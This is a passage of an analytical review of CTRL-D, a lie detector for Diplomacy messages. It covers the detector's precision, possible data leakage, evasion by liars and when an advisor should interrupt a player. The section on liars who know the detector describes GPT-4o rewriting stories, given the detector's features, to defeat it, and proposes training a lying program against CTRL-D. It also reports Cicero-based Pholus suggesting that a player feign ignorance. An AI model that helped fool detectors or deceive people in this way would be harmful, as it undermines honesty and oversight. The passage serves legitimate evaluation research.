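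CTRL-D was correct on 16 of 22 flags, which gives an interval of 52% to 87% for its precision. Even 80 correct out of 110 would give an interval of 64% to 80%. Llama was correct on 29 of 103, an interval of 20% to 37%, so CTRL-D was probably more precise in this test too. CTRL-D's drop from 95% to 73% is less certain. If its true precision were the same in both tests, samples of 20 and 22 flags would differ by this much about one time in ten.

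The reviewers checked only flagged messages, so they may have expected to find lies and confirmed too many. Mixing in unflagged messages would have reduced this risk.

### Did the training and test messages come from the same games?

A detector can score well by recognising material from its training data, a problem called *data leakage*. Peskov and colleagues limited it by never splitting a game between training and test data. *Should I Trust You?* describes its 1,000 test messages only as a sample from "the rest of dataset", after the researchers chose the training messages. Taken literally, this means that training and test messages came from the same twelve games.

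To see the danger, take a player who sends an ally 30 lies in a row about one scheme, as Italy did when it turned against Germany. CTRL-D trained on 1,844 of the 17,289 messages in the data. If the researchers had drawn those at random, the chance that at least one of the 30 was among them would be:

1 − (1 − 1,844/17,289)³⁰ ≈ 0.97

The classifier could then learn that messages about a particular scheme, or in a particular player's style, are lies, and recognise similar messages in the test set. It would score well without learning anything that helps it detect lies in a new game. Using the board values carries a similar risk, because messages from the same turn share a board position and often concern the same plan.

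However, the number of lies in the test set suggests that the researchers may have kept the training and test games separate. The 344 training messages that experts had annotated contained 59 lies. Even if the other 1,500 training messages contained none, at most 5.4% of the remaining messages would be lies, or about 54 in a sample of 1,000. The test set had 80, nearly four standard deviations more. In Peskov and colleagues' two test games, 8.4% of messages were lies, or about 84 in 1,000, so the researchers may have drawn their sample from those games without saying so. Leakage is therefore possible but not established, and a list of the games used would settle the question.

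Outside games, Velutharambath and colleagues tested models on topics absent from the training data. Every model scored below random guessing on their first German collection of arguments, but the trained models kept an F1 of 0.7 to 0.8 on DecOp, an older collection of opinions on subjects such as euthanasia and cannabis. Properly separating training and test data doesn't always lower the score, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

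The same study shows how a detector can benefit from patterns specific to one dataset. Giving language models a few labelled examples similar to the text being judged raised the F1 to 0.7 or more on DecOp and a collection of one-sentence statements. On the researchers' own collections, the best meaningful scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance, whichever instructions the models received.

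### Numbers that disagree

The earlier draft of *Should I Trust You?* contains several inconsistencies. In one, the text gives the precision of Peskov and colleagues' LSTM as 0.104, while the table gives 0.263. The table is more likely to be right, because its precision and recall produce the printed F1 of 0.207. A precision of 0.104 would give an F1 of about 0.129. CTRL-D is far ahead with either figure, but the lower one makes the LSTM look hardly better than random flagging.

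The counts of lies don't match. The draft reports 842 lies in Peskov and colleagues' data, but its five categories of lies add up to 824, possibly because someone swapped two digits. *UNIDECOR*, which took the same 17,289 messages from a public archive, counts 887. Llama's recall in direct judgment, 0.551, fits 43 lies caught out of 78, not a total of 80. Perhaps the model gave no usable answer for two of them. These differences wouldn't change which detector looks best, but they make the results harder to reproduce.

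The choice of measure is a bigger problem. The draft of *Should I Trust You?* set out to maximise recall, but the abstract of the published version emphasises high precision. If researchers choose the measure after seeing the results, they can make almost any detector look successful, because flagging more messages usually raises recall and flagging fewer usually raises precision.

### New games, players and languages

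A detector is more useful if it works on people and situations its developers never saw. *UNIDECOR* tested this by training the language model RoBERTa on each of 14 English datasets in turn and testing it on all of them. Models generally did better when the test data resembled the training data. A model trained on hotel reviews had an F1 of 0.76 for deceptive reviews in another dataset, which covered hotels and electronics. A model trained on that second dataset had an F1 of 0.66 on the first.

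For Diplomacy and the Mafiascum forum games, the F1 on lies was zero because the models had learned to answer "truthful" every time. Their accuracy, 0.95 for Diplomacy and 0.77 for Mafiascum, matches the share of truthful entries in each dataset, so the zero F1 is not strong evidence against transfer between games. The researchers attribute the models' behavior to the shortage of lies in Diplomacy and the length of the Mafiascum documents, which average almost 4,700 words and punctuation marks.

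The correlations between wording and lies are more informative. A negative number in this table means the feature was more common in deceptive text.

| Feature | Diplomacy | Mafiascum |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Complexity (Gunning fog index) | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| "I" and similar words | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Words about the future | −0.01 | +0.02 |

Lies in Diplomacy tended to be longer, but the correlation was only 0.10, so length accounts for about 1% of the variation in whether a message was a lie. In Mafiascum, length did not predict deception at all, although the two datasets have fairly similar vocabularies. Part of the difference must come from the data, since Mafiascum labels players rather than single messages. Still, a detector trained on Diplomacy to rate long messages as more likely to be lies would gain nothing from doing so in these Mafia games.

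The test on Meta's games is the best evidence that CTRL-D can transfer at all. CTRL-D was trained on messages from Backstabbr and then judged messages from webDiplomacy, a different website. Reviewers confirmed most of its flags, so the classifier must have learned something that holds beyond the twelve original games. But both tests used Diplomacy, and applying measures like Bait, Switch and Edge to Mafia or Avalon would first require building a program that can evaluate those games.

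Players' backgrounds may also matter. Research reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues suggests that liars use "I" less in individualistic cultures but more in collectivistic ones. People writing in a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts, which are commonly associated with lying, even when they are honest. Nearly all the players in Peskov and colleagues' games spoke English as their first language, so a detector trained on those games could misjudge honest players from other backgrounds, and readers could not tell this from an overall precision figure.

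Velutharambath and colleagues' tests can't show whether a detector that works in one language would work in another, because models did about equally badly in German and English.

### Liars who know how the detector works

All the tests of CTRL-D used finished games, whose players had no detector to evade. Players who know about a detector can change what they write. Peskov and colleagues suggest that liars may do best to be brief, and the correlation with message length is consistent with this.

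Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, used 505 stories about personal experiences, 262 of them invented. They had GPT-4o rewrite the invented stories to fool a detector that counted words and short phrases. They gave GPT-4o the ten features the detector relied on most and the detector's estimate of how likely each story was to be true. The detector's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, which is chance level, and the share of invented stories it caught fell from 80% to 55%. The rewritten stories kept nearly the same meaning.

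The rewriting worked only when it was tailored to its target. When Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the stories for human readers instead, the detector's accuracy stayed at 63%. A liar who doesn't know how a detector works may therefore gain little by rewording. But if the detector is publicly available, a player could learn a lot about it by testing different versions of a message before sending one.

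Bait, Switch and Edge should be harder to evade, because they depend on what the offer asks for and what each side could gain or lose. Suppose Italy wants France's help and plans to betray it. Italy has three ways to make its offer look safer:

- It can make the offer less attractive, which lowers Bait, but then France is less likely to accept.
- It can ask for something that leaves France less exposed, which lowers Switch, but then the betrayal does less damage.
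- It can ask for help that it needs less, which lowers Edge, but then it profits less from France's trust.

Each of these puts Italy at some disadvantage, whereas replacing "sincerely" with another word does not. If the argument is right, even a liar who evades the detector will do less harm.

However, the argument applies only if the detector finds the whole offer and Cicero's estimates are accurate. Italy could make its proposal too vague to parse correctly, or spread it over several messages. It could also lie without proposing anything, by inventing a rumour about Turkey or promising lasting friendship. In its first test, CTRL-D caught no lies that lacked a parsed proposal. Its classifier also uses the message text, so rewording the same offer might change the result.

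| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rewording can defeat a simple word-based detector | Tested on written stories, not on games |
| Rewording can defeat CTRL-D | Argued from the fact that its classifier reads the text |
| Lies without proposals usually escape CTRL-D | Supported by its first test, in which players weren't trying to evade it |
| Avoiding the board signals costs a liar some advantage | Argued from the formulas |

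The last claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take a program that lies for profit, penalise it whenever CTRL-D flags an offer, and let it keep learning. If the argument holds, the program's profit from lying should fall. If the profit stays the same, the program has found a way around the detector, and its messages should show how.

### What an evaluation should report

At a minimum, readers need the following information to judge a detector:

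- The number of messages, lies, flags and correct flags behind every percentage, with intervals that allow for messages from the same game being related.
- The games and players that supplied the training and test messages, and any overlap between them.
- How the researchers chose the test messages, what share were lies, and what the precision would be at other realistic shares.
- The measure of success and the threshold for flagging a message, both fixed before the test.
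- The score of the same classifier without the board values, and the judgments of the human receivers on the same messages.
- Reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of unflagged messages, if the players didn't label their own lies.
- Whether the players knew about the detector and had a reason to evade it.

Much of this needs no new data. Researchers could train CTRL-D on eleven of Peskov and colleagues' twelve games, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until each game had been tested once. If recall stayed at 24%, CTRL-D would correctly flag about 200 lies instead of 19. If precision were 92%, its interval would be roughly 88% to 95%, before allowing for related messages. The spread of scores across the twelve games would show how large that allowance should be.

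## When should an advisor interrupt a player?

An advisor should interrupt when the expected benefit of stopping a bad deal outweighs the expected harm of casting doubt on a good one. How likely a lie must be to justify interrupting depends on what the player stands to lose and how the advisor words the warning, since evidence too weak for an accusation may still justify a question.

### Where the idea of friction comes from

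*Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) argues for putting back some of the friction that software designers usually try to remove, where friction means anything that slows a user down. It defines *positive friction* as an intentional move that slows a conversation to get a better long-term result, even if the user finds it unwelcome.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded both this work and CTRL-D through its Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) programme. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue to help warfighters* (2023), DARPA invited proposals in November 2023 and planned 18 months of work, with mission planning and reconnaissance among the possible uses. DARPA worried that people would accept the output of AI models uncritically. Its *Friction for Accountability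 in Conversational Transactions* gives "Have you explored other options?" as an example of what a program might ask when someone is making a decision.

CTRL-D addresses a different danger, in which the doubtful proposal comes from another player rather than from the program. In both cases, someone is about to act on a proposal without examining it. But a lie detector can also make DARPA's original problem worse, because its warnings are AI output too, and a player may accept them just as uncritically.

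Jordan Boyd-Graber, one of the researchers behind CTRL-D, described a similar helper earlier. In the University of Maryland's *Advancing AI to Spot Deceit with Diplomacy*, he says the aim is less to detect lies directly than to build "a copilot over your shoulder" that voices doubt when, say, a Nigerian prince sends an email. The article also describes a $985,000 DARPA award for research on defending people against such manipulation. It is undated, but it says Peskov had finished his doctorate in December, and his thesis is from 2022, so it probably dates from early 2023, before DARPA announced FACT.

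### The threshold for a warning

Suppose an advisor is deciding whether to warn France about an offer from Italy. Let p be the probability that the offer is a lie. Let L be what France saves by heeding the warning if the offer is a lie, and C what France loses by heeding it if the offer is honest. The warning is worth giving if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

If L and C are equal, the advisor should interrupt only when a lie is more likely than not. If L is twice C, a probability of lying above one in three is enough.

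By the same rule, a player should heed every warning from a given detector only if L is more than (1 − p) / p times C, where p is now the detector's precision.

| Detector | Precision | Heeding every warning pays if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct judgment, in a test with 8% lies | 9.5% | 9.5 × C |
| Llama, direct judgment, with 4.9% lies | about 6% | about 16 × C |
| CTRL-D, on Meta's games | 73% | 0.38 × C |
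| CTRL-D, in the test with 8% lies | 95% | 0.05 × C |

The second row is the fairer one for Llama, because 4.9% is the share of lies in all of Peskov and colleagues' games. A player would need to lose 16 times as much from a successful lie as from a rejected honest offer. Some lies in Diplomacy, such as one that opens the way to a player's home supply centres, do that much damage, but most do not.

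The board can supply estimates of C and L for a particular offer. C is the same as Bait, one of CTRL-D's three values, because Bait measures what a player gives up by declining an honest offer. In the invented example in which Italy asked France to support an attack on Munich, Bait was 0.05. L depends on how France would do if Italy attacked Marseilles. That was worth 0.10 to France if its army had stayed to support Italy. Suppose it is worth 0.16 if the army has gone home. Then L is 0.06, and the threshold is:

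0.05 / (0.05 + 0.06) ≈ 0.45

CTRL-D doesn't calculate the 0.16, so an advisor would need one more estimate from the value function. Using Switch (0.12) for L would set the threshold too low, at 0.29, because Switch includes in the loss the gains from an honest partnership, which a lying Italy was never going to provide.

So far, the calculation assumes that France heeds the warning and that the interruption itself costs nothing. Suppose instead that France heeds only a share h of warnings, and that each one costs k in time and attention whether France heeds it or not. The rule becomes:

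p > (C + k/h) / (C + L)

If k is 0.005, the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.55 when France heeds half of the warnings, and to 0.91 when France heeds only one in ten. False alarms therefore do lasting damage, because a player who has learned to ignore the advisor is hardly worth interrupting even when the advisor is fairly sure.

### How many warnings would a player get?

Players in Peskov and colleagues' twelve games sent 17,289 messages, and *Should I Trust You?* counts 842 of them as lies. Each game had seven players, so the average player received about 206 messages per game, ten of them lies.

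In the test on 1,000 messages, Llama's direct judgment flagged 45.5% and CTRL-D flagged 2%. Applied to 206 messages, these rates give about 94 warnings from Llama and four from CTRL-D. The estimate of four is probably too high, because the test contained more lies than usual. The next table applies each detector's error rates to the average player, who tells ten lies. It includes the version of CTRL-D that used RoBERTa to read the text.

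| Detector | Warnings per player per game | Lies caught | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct judgment | about 93 | about 5 | about 88 |
| CTRL-D | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| CTRL-D with RoBERTa | 6.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

In a game that lasts a month, Llama would interrupt three times a day, and CTRL-D about once every 11 days. Real games would vary a lot around these averages, because a player who is knocked out early receives fewer messages and one who shares a border with a skilled liar receives more lies. The table also counts every flagged message as a separate warning. An advisor could interrupt less often by giving one warning for a scheme that runs through several messages.

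Players already suspect some honest messages without an advisor. In Peskov and colleagues' two test games, each player suspected about nine on average. CTRL-D would add one false alarm about every five games, while Llama would add 88 in every game.

People working together interrupt one another to prompt thought, but much less often than Llama would. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of conversations in which 500 groups of five people tried to solve a logic puzzle with cards. Each group averaged 3.46 questions or remarks that added no new information but prompted the others to reason, which is about one utterance in ten. The right number for Diplomacy could be different, but too much friction seems to be as bad as too little. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which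 coloured highlights marked doubtful claims in a text. Readers skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened for no benefit when there was too much.

### A program or a human advisor?

Boyd-Graber's copilot would show every flag directly to the player. A human advisor who received the same flags could weigh them against everything else known about the sender and withhold some.

How much a flag should change the advisor's mind depends on the detector's recall and its false-alarm rate:

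odds of a lie after the flag = odds before × recall / false-alarm rate

The multiplier is about 220 for CTRL-D and 1.2 for Llama's direct judgment. CTRL-D's false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm, so its true multiplier could be anywhere from about 40 to more than 1,000.

Suppose Austria has kept its word for years, and Italy's advisor thinks there is only a 2% chance that Austria's latest message is a lie. A flag from CTRL-D would raise this to about 82%, or to 44% if the multiplier is only 40. A flag from Llama would raise it to 2.4%, which is too small a change to justify interrupting. An advisor can't make good use of a detector that flags nearly half of all messages, because its flags contain almost no information.

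An advisor can make good use of a detector that is fairly precise but catches more lies, such as the RoBERTa version. About two of its six flags per game would be wrong, but these won't harm the player if the advisor recognises them and says nothing. The advisor might notice, for instance, that Russia and Austria have independently told Italy the same thing. The University of Maryland article notes that even a time stamp can help if a player is lying about their time zone.

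But human advisors need time to think, and face-to-face players get only fifteen minutes to talk before most turns. Advisors may also pass on flags without questioning them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied this kind of overreliance with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. The researchers tried three ways of making people think before they accepted a suggestion:

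- People made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- People waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

Together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't.

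The first design would suit a human advisor well. Writing down an estimate of p before seeing the flag gives the advisor a number to put into the formula above. It also keeps the advisor from counting the same evidence twice, which could happen if one oddly worded sentence caused both the flag and the advisor's own doubts.

### What a false alarm costs

Bait covers only the part of C that is lost on the board. A false alarm can also damage the alliance.

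CTRL-D raised one false alarm in its first test, when it flagged Germany's honest offer to Russia. If an advisor had told Russia that the offer was a lie, Russia might have pulled its army in Silesia back to Warsaw and missed its chance in Galicia. It might also have dismissed Germany's useful warning about Austria.

Germany would then have seen that Russia ignored its advice. If Russia had also moved units towards the German border as a precaution, Germany could have taken this for the start of an attack and prepared one of its own. In the worst case, a false alarm leads the warned player to betray the other by attacking first.

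These losses can change the decision. In the example with France and Italy, suppose France loses another 0.10 in cooperation by doubting an honest Italy. C rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the threshold for a warning rises from 0.45 to 0.71. Reviewers confirmed 73% of CTRL-D's flags on Meta's games, so a flag from CTRL-D alone would only just justify a warning.

The damage also depends on what the advisor says. If the advisor only suggests asking Italy a question, France can still accept the offer after a good answer, so C might be as low as 0.01. A liar will sometimes have a good answer too, so suppose the question saves France only half as much, with L at 0.03. The threshold is still only 0.25, far lower than for an accusation.

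### Four ways to interrupt

All the examples in this table concern Italy's offer to attack Munich with French support.

| Form | What the advisor might say | What the advisor has to judge | Risk if Italy is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | "Italy is lying to you." | Whether Italy is lying | France refuses or confronts Italy |
| Question for the sender | "Ask Italy what its army in Piedmont will do." | Whether an answer would help | Italy tires of being questioned |
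| Delay | "Don't promise anything yet." | Whether there is time to wait | The turn ends without a deal |
| Statement of the loss | "If Italy attacks Marseilles instead, you will probably lose it." | How much France has at risk | France guards against an attack that never comes |

An accusation is the clearest warning, but it requires strong evidence, and the player may resist it. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can react against unrequested advice that contradicts what they already think. Softening the accusation with a probability, such as "73% likely to be a lie", may not help much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, reports that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect.

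An advisor that asks a question doesn't have to judge whether someone is lying. Nath and colleagues point out that an intervention can make people re-examine a belief without asserting or denying it. In simulations by İnan and colleagues, a program that had to put objects in the right places succeeded 59% of the time when it could ask questions and 51% when it worked in silence. When it also stated its assumptions and gave extra details, success fell to 46%. The researchers think the talking used up the limited number of steps. Diplomacy players also have a time limit.

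The user in those simulations was another program with no reason to lie, but Italy could answer France's question with a second lie. The question may still be useful because it can turn a vague assurance into a promise about a particular unit. If Italy says the army in Piedmont will move to Tuscany, France can check this against Italy's orders before considering the next offer.

A delay gives the player time to think but no new information. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, include "cooling off" among the uses of friction, for decisions that people make in the heat of the moment. A player excited by a generous offer may need that. But delays add up when an advisor warns often. At 30 seconds each, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, CTRL-D's warnings would take up little more than a minute of a whole game, and Llama's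 about 46 minutes. A delay near the end of a turn could also use up the time the player needed to question the sender.

An advisor that states the loss leaves the player to judge honesty. The advisor estimates C and L, and the player, who has been talking to Italy for weeks, estimates p. With the original example's threshold of 0.45, the advisor could tell France to accept only if it thinks Italy is at least 55% likely to keep its word. France doesn't have to accuse anyone, and it may find a safer version of the deal. For example, it could ask Italy to move its army out of Piedmont this turn and offer support against Munich next turn.

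This kind of warning is only as accurate as Cicero's estimates. The advisor also has to translate those estimates into terms anyone can understand, such as losing Marseilles, because few players would know what to do with a loss of 0.06.

Research on similar prompts gives only weak support for it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks. Three of the plans contained deliberate errors. Some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, some did both, and the rest only had to click to proceed.

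People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance, so neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked. Doing both was no better. The researchers conclude that asking about assumptions works best, but after they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of correctly judging the AI's work were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group without a prompt. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

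Telling a player what they could lose is similar to asking the "what if" question, so these results are a reason for caution. But Ghosh and colleagues' participants had to imagine the consequences themselves, while a Diplomacy advisor can name the province in danger. An advisor could also state the assumption behind a deal, for example by telling France that the deal is safe only if the army in Piedmont stays out of Marseilles.

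An advisor who made such a statement about every offer would soon become tiresome, because most joint plans leave each side somewhat exposed. About 8% of the messages that experts annotated for CTRL-D's training were proposals. The researchers didn't choose those messages at random, but if the share is roughly right, a player receives about 17 proposals in a game. The advisor could comment only on those where the loss would be large, and only once the player begins to enter orders that rely on the promise. It would then not interrupt the player about offers they were going to refuse anyway.

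## Do players decide better with such help?

It is still unclear whether warnings about lies help Diplomacy players make better decisions. The closest experiment in Diplomacy tested a program that suggests moves and messages. Players gained slightly more supply centres in turns when they saw both kinds of suggestion. In experiments outside Diplomacy, people judged honesty more accurately when shown an algorithm's verdict, but the benefit depended on when they saw it.

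### Cicero as an advisor

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes Pholus, an advisor built from Cicero. Pholus suggested moves and messages to a human player and updated these suggestions each time the player sent a message. It did not warn players about incoming lies, so the study tested only strategic advice.

The researchers ran 12 games with 41 players, totalling 1,070 player turns and 117 hours of play. Each game had two to five people and lasted about three hours. The novices came from university board game clubs and had never played Diplomacy. The veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of four settings every turn. They then used linear regression to relate the setting to the supply centres the player gained or lost.

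| Advice that turn | Relation to supply centres gained |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly negative (about −0.05) |
| Messages only | Negative |
| Moves only | Slightly positive |
| Moves and messages | Most positive |

A coefficient of −0.05 amounts to one supply centre every 20 turns. The paper gives no significance tests, so chance could explain some of these differences, including the odd result that message suggestions hurt on their own but helped when combined with moves.

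Gu and colleagues conclude that advice lets novices compete with veterans. As they describe it, their regression estimates a single effect of advice for both groups, so it can't show which group gained more. Their other evidence comes from five games in which novices received both kinds of advice. Only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with. Normally three or four of the seven players are eliminated. But if each of the five games had one novice with an even chance of elimination, there would be at most one elimination among them about 19% of the time by luck alone.

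Players turned down most of the advice.

| | Move suggestions accepted | Message suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players accepted little of the advice but still seemed to benefit, so the researchers infer that reading advice can help even when players don't follow it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Players who don't accept a suggestion may also still use it. For example, Pholus once suggested the message "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning that two equal units should block each other there, and the player typed almost the same question by hand. Novices' orders also overlapped with the suggested ones. On average, 80% matched at the start of a turn, and the overlap fell by 10% by the end. The researchers take this fall as a sign that novices weren't following the program blindly.

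In one game, a player had good reason to ignore Pholus. Playing Italy, they had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested feigning ignorance. The player instead asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and Warsaw held. Pholus couldn't account for broader plans, so it also sometimes recommended attacking a country that the player wanted as an ally. A warning based on Cicero's estimates could have the same weakness.

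The players also marked their own messages as true or false and guessed whether the messages they received were true. These labels could show whether advice changes how many lies players believe, but Gu and colleagues report only how the advice affected supply centres and how much of it players used.

### Advisor, coach or delegate

If players ignore most suggestions, one remedy is to let the program act for them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared this with two gentler forms of help. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in 81 groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and had private values for them. On each turn, one player offered a trade, and the other two accepted or declined.

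Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The *Advisor* recommended an offer or an answer, which the player could change.
- The *Coach* commented on a decision that the player had already drafted.
- The *Delegate* made the decision itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could choose each turn whether to use the help. The researchers measured a group's gains as a share of the most it could have earned. Groups without AI in an earlier study had averaged 0.537 on this measure.

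| Help available | Used it to make offers | Used it to answer offers | Change in group's gains | Adjusted p-value | Would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 54.9% | 28.5% | +0.006 | 1.00 | 44.0% |
| Coach | 43.4% | 27.3% | +0.026 | 1.00 | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 48.5% | 26.4% | +0.084 | 0.10 | 19.3% |

Another 21.4% of players wanted no AI help. Only the Delegate came close to a clear improvement, and its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The baseline groups also came from an earlier study, which makes the comparison weaker than one with groups randomly assigned to play without AI.

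Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter", meaning that people with an Advisor or a Coach ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. Players did change 29% of the Advisor's offers before sending them. But accepted offers made with the Advisor's help were worth a combined 3.20 per trade to the two sides, almost as much as the Delegate's 3.29. The gap was larger between trades that people proposed without AI, which were worth 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. The researchers suggest that good offers from the Delegate improved everyone else's offers, though they acknowledge that skilled players may have been more likely to decline its help.

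Time pressure may also have favoured the Delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. Someone using the Advisor then had to read the suggestion and decide what to do with it, while the Delegate acted at once.

Players used AI least when deciding how to answer an offer, which is the task closest to what a Diplomacy player does after a warning. With the Coach, they kept their first answer 96% of the time, even when it recommended the opposite. An advisor that waits until a player has decided to trust another player may therefore have little influence.

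The experiment is weak support for letting a program make the final decision in Diplomacy. Its trades took effect as soon as someone accepted them, so nobody could break an agreement. In Diplomacy, the program would have to judge whether Italy will keep its word, and CTRL-D misses about three-quarters of lies. The program would also have to know which alliances the player wants to keep. Leaving the decision with the player makes more sense.

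Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the program acts unless the user vetoes its decision in time. In Diplomacy, a program could enter safe orders in advance, such as sending the French army home to Marseilles, and the player could replace them. This would go further than advice, and a player who forgot to replace the orders could let down an honest ally.

### Seeing the verdict before or after

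*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested warnings about deception directly. The study used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging more than £13,000. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal. As in Diplomacy, they make promises that nobody can enforce and then reveal their choices at the same time.

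In the first experiment, 615 people watched clips and predicted what contestants would do. They were right 53.5% of the time, about as often as someone who always guessed "split". An algorithm was right 65.6% of the time on clips it hadn't seen in training. It used facial expressions, voices and words, but also facts such as the contestant's age and the size of the prize, so not all of its advantage came from recognising how liars behave.

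In the second experiment, 597 people each watched the same 20 clips. Two groups saw flags on four of the clips, two marked as very likely to steal and two as very likely to split. One group saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it afterwards, when entering a prediction. A third group saw no flags, and its results below are for the same four clips. The researchers didn't tell anyone how accurate the algorithm was.

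| | No flag | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the algorithm predicted "steal" | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct when the algorithm predicted "split" | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Average of the two | 52% | 64% | 55% |

Only "steal" flags shown before the clip led to a clearly significant improvement. The same flags had much less effect when shown afterwards, and that small improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.08). People who saw the flags late said they had relied mainly on their own judgement. Even people who saw the flags early would have done better by following all of them, because three out of four were correct.

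Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which used written stories about people's lives. Participants read each story before they saw the algorithm's prediction, and they often overruled it. Their accuracy was no better than chance, even though the algorithm did better than chance.

These findings conflict with the idea that people should decide before seeing the program's judgement, which reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with pictures of meals. People who decide first are less likely to accept bad advice, but they also make less use of good advice, so the better order depends on how reliable the detector is. CTRL-D's flags are usually right, so it would make sense to show them above the message before the player reads it. Showing a flag from Llama's direct judgement that early could turn a player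 against an honest ally, because those flags are usually wrong.

An early flag may also have less effect in Diplomacy than on television clips. Viewers of the clips were judging strangers, while a Diplomacy player may have been talking to the sender for weeks. Even a flag that appears above the message comes after the player has formed an opinion of the sender.

### Do verdicts make people accuse more?

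A player who becomes more accurate may also become more willing to accuse others. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained an algorithm to tell them apart. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, earning £0.50 for a correct answer. These judges knew that half of the statements were false. They also knew that the writer was sure of a bonus only if the judge didn't call the statement a lie, so a false accusation could cost an honest writer money.

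The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group judged without the algorithm, another always saw its verdict, and a third could buy the verdict for £0.05. The fourth could ask for a verdict but never received one, so the researchers could check whether people who wanted one were more inclined to accuse anyway. They found no clear difference.

The numbers of accusations in this table follow from the published percentages.

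| | Accuracy | Accusations | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 46.5% | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict always shown | 56.5% | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict available for £0.05 | 50.8% | 162 | 83 | 79 |
| Algorithm alone, on 510 statements | 66.9% | 326 | 206 | 120 |

Without help, people accused only 19% of writers, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. When everyone saw the verdict, correct accusations more than doubled and wrong ones hardly increased. When people had to buy the verdict, correct and wrong accusations both increased. Accuracy differed by about six percentage points between these two groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

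People were much more likely to act on a verdict of "lie" if they had asked for the algorithm's help. Of those who paid for a verdict and got "lie", 85% made an accusation, compared with 40% of those who were shown that verdict automatically. Only 31% of people in the third group bought a verdict, but those who did relied on it heavily, even though more than a third of the algorithm's accusations were wrong.

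Such reliance would do much more harm in Diplomacy, where lies are rare. The algorithm caught 81% of lies but also flagged 47% of true statements. If 5% of messages were lies, its precision would be:

0.05 × 0.81 / (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.47) ≈ 0.08

Only about one accusation in twelve would be correct. An advisor that answers players' questions about particular messages should therefore tell them how often its accusations are correct, because the players who ask may be the least likely to doubt the answer.

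The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues can't show how much warnings would change what Diplomacy players do, because its judges could only accept a statement or accuse the writer. A Diplomacy player can also act on a doubt without voicing it. For example, a player who controls France and privately doubts Italy can guard Marseilles and remain friendly. More suspicion may therefore lead to more careful orders without leading to more accusations.

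### A live trial

The CTRL-D paper leaves a test with live players for future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one since. To find out whether CTRL-D's warnings help, researchers could randomly divide the players in each game into three groups.

| Group | Warnings | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | None | How players do without help |
| Random warnings | As many as the detector gives, on messages chosen at random | The effect of being interrupted, and the harm done by false alarms |
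| Detector warnings | On messages that CTRL-D flags | Whether the detector helps beyond making players cautious |

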